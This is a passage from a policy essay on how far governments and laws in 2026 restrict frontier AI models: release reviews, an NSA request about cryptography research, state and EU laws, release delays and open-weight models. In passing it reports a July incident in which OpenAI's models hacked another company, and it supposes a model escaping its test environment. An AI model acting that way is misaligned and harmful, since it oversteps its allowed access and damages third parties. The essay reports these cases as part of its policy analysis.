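Within two weeks of the letter, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened the model on 26 June to about 20 partners, whom officials had approved one by one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*. It released the model to everyone on 9 July, after the government agreed. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary but said it didn't want such a process to become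 the "long-term default". The experts forecast a 50 per cent chance of a government restriction by 2030, and the result may depend on whether a request like this counts as one.

The public can't read the rules that officials apply in these reviews. The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He doesn't name the models or say whether developers later released them in a changed form, so the reviews may have delayed them by only a few weeks. If the models were blocked permanently, they could be the closest case yet of institutions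 keeping advanced AI out of everyday use.

### The request about cryptography

A later dispute was about research rather than release. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency wanted the companies to stop, and then to leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with it. VandeHei writes that one fear among officials was that China might steal the results, and that it is unclear whether every laboratory complied.

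In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI report that their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses don't affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies have restricted access to the findings, won't publish their methods, and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They announce no pause, and they defend the research on the grounds that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act and that adversaries could make the same discoveries anyway.

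The NSA disputed the reports on 8 December and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). It may still have made some kind of request, since a pause in one narrow field needn't slow AI as a whole. The public hasn't lost access to any model as a result. At most, chatbots will refuse more questions about code-breaking.

### What the laws on frontier models can forbid

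Legislators have been writing laws specifically for frontier models, but the American ones mostly make developers publish and report things:

| Law | Dates | Main duties of large developers | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
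| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | They can restrict or withdraw a model |

The California law also requires a developer to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. A developer can break the law by ignoring its own safety framework, but it largely decides what to promise in that framework. The penalties are small relative to these companies' revenue. New York's act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

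California and New York both came close to banning dangerous releases. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature put a similar ban in the first version of the RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's SB 53. Both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require developers to publish safety information, but neither bans dangerous releases.

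Reporting can still lead to restrictions indirectly. If an incident report shows that a model escaped its test environment, an attorney general can sue under ordinary consumer law, as California has done over OpenAI's July hacking incident. A judge can then order changes. An auditor's bad report might also frighten a developer's insurers or customers. But these routes take time, and the model is usually on sale meanwhile.

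The European Union has the clearest written power to restrict the release of AI models. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's permission before a release, so it can mainly act only afterwards. Its power also covers only the European market, so a developer that disagreed could leave Europe and keep selling everywhere else.

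The strongest American action so far therefore relied on old trade controls not designed for chatbots. It was fast because it skipped the hearings, evidence and appeals that a law written for AI would probably require. Skipping them also makes the action a weak basis for a decades-long restriction, because a court could reject its legal theory and the next Commerce Secretary could stop sending letters.

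### How long developers hold models back

The known gaps between developers using a model and anyone else getting access to it are much shorter than the many years that would support the narrower claim that frontier models will stay out of the public's hands. The longest gap in the table is from 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news.

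| Model | Restricted from | General access | Length of restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | Nearly 9 months |
| Mythos Preview, until a model of its class | April 2026 | 9 June 2026, with safeguards | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Fable 5 | 12 June 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |

This sample is biased, however, because a restriction's length is known only once it has ended. The table therefore omits any model that its developer has never released, including any that the NSA rejected for good, and those would be the best evidence for the strong version. It also excludes the time that developers spent using each model themselves before customers first lost access or selected outsiders first got it.

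Developers can also release a model while restricting some of its abilities. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5 but blocks much of the hacking that Mythos 5 will do for approved organisations. In September, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first keep the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Developers could keep up this kind of restriction for years, since most customers want help with tasks that don't involve hacking, such as tax returns, and would hardly notice it.

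Open-weight models limit how long any restriction can work. In late 2026 the best of them, most of which are Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models. Moonshot released its Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights on 4 November. The company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in October 2026. The model was still much better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent.

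If open-weight models match each new ability eight months after it is developed, an American company that withholds an ability for five years delays public access by only eight months. People would need some hardware to run the open models, but not much by the industry's standards. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

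The gap between open and closed models could grow if Chinese companies decide to sell their best models instead of giving the weights away, or if their government forbids them to publish the weights. The gap may already be larger than it appears, because outsiders can only compare open models with the closed ones they have seen, and a developer may have a much better model that it has never shown anyone.

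### Influence from inside the laboratory

A model that stays in the laboratory can still affect ordinary people, although the strong version is usually taken to mean that AI would matter little to them. Researchers found the weaknesses in cryptography with models that no customer could use. The findings prompted the NSA to tell organisations to move to new encryption, sooner than even the companies expected, according to VandeHei. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems in the first half of 2027, having previously planned to take several years. Banks and phone makers also have to replace theirs, which will change the software their customers use.

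Some results from restricted models reach the public in published papers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affects any system now in use, but anyone designing a signature scheme can learn from the HAWK attack without access to the model.

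A new chip design or drug molecule could reach the world in the same way, although the drug would still need clinical trials. Confinement is therefore a weaker limit than it sounds on anything people can write down and hand over, but a much stronger one on work that has to happen where the customer is, such as driving a taxi or running a company's accounts.

Developers also use unreleased models to build better ones. AP (2026), citing an independent monitoring group, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier. On the same day METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and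 that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The doubling is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

If it is roughly right, though, the gap between the models laboratories use and those available to the public could grow even if release delays stay the same. At double the pace, a model that a developer keeps to itself for six months is as far ahead of the public's models as one kept for a year used to be.

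Release dates can't show this, so outsiders need figures from inside the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer divides its computing power between uses. California already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Neither the measurements nor the summaries would show the public how good the unreleased models are, but a sharp rise in the share of research done by AI would be a strong hint.

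### Whether restraint gets harder with time

In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett examines whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. He considers a plan in which countries ban training runs above a certain size, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, and inspect each other's centres. People could keep using existing models unless those models were catastrophically dangerous.

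He lists 15 developments that could defeat such a plan and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. One is progress in algorithms, which he cites estimates of as reducing the computing needed by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, in three years it would take about 3,700 at the slower rate, and a single chip would be more than enough at the faster rate. Inspectors could probably find a building with 3,700 chips, but they couldn't search every office for a single chip.

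Restrictions also become harder to enforce once a dangerous model exists, even if nobody releases it. Developers make many copies of a model during normal training, and there is no known way for a country to prove to its rivals that it has deleted them all. Every government would then have to worry that someone was running a hidden copy, which is much harder to police than a huge training run. If the weights became public, thousands of people might download them within days.

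Barnett also expects people to become dependent on AI. As businesses, armed forces and households rely on it more, the downsides of restraint will become more obvious, and investors will have bet large sums on its continued improvement. Some people may grow attached to AI companions. He thinks this dependence would be difficult but not impossible to undo, and accepts that job losses or criminal misuse could turn the public against AI. His plan would avoid part of the problem by letting people keep the models they already have.

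This bears mainly on the strong version of the forecast. Barnett asks whether governments could stop developers from building more powerful AI, which would require agreement between rival states and a count of the world's chips. A medical board needs neither to stop AI from prescribing. Even if all 15 developments happened, the middle version might still hold, as long as licensing boards kept their restrictions in place.

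Others, including some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists, expect restraint to get easier because accidents will frighten people into accepting it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that several security breaches involving advanced models, including the July incident in which OpenAI's models hacked another company, led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs.

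Both sides could be right, since an accident makes people want restrictions more, while dependence on AI makes restrictions more disruptive. The events of 2026 don't yet favour either side. The government's harshest action, against Fable 5, followed a researchers' report, not an attack, and officials reversed it within three weeks. The July hack, a real intrusion into another company's systems, led to lawsuits and demands for new rules, but the public kept access to chatbots.

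The Fable 5 case is also a poor guide to later withdrawals, because the model had been on sale for only three days. Businesses that had connected it to their software could switch to Opus 4.8, and probably few had reorganised their work around the new model. If a government withdrew a model after three years, hospitals and banks might no longer employ the people who used to do the model's work. The government could reduce the damage by leaving the previous generation of models running, as the Commerce Department did in June. An order to go back one generation would therefore be far easier to keep in place than an order to stop using AI, but it would restrict much less of what AI does.
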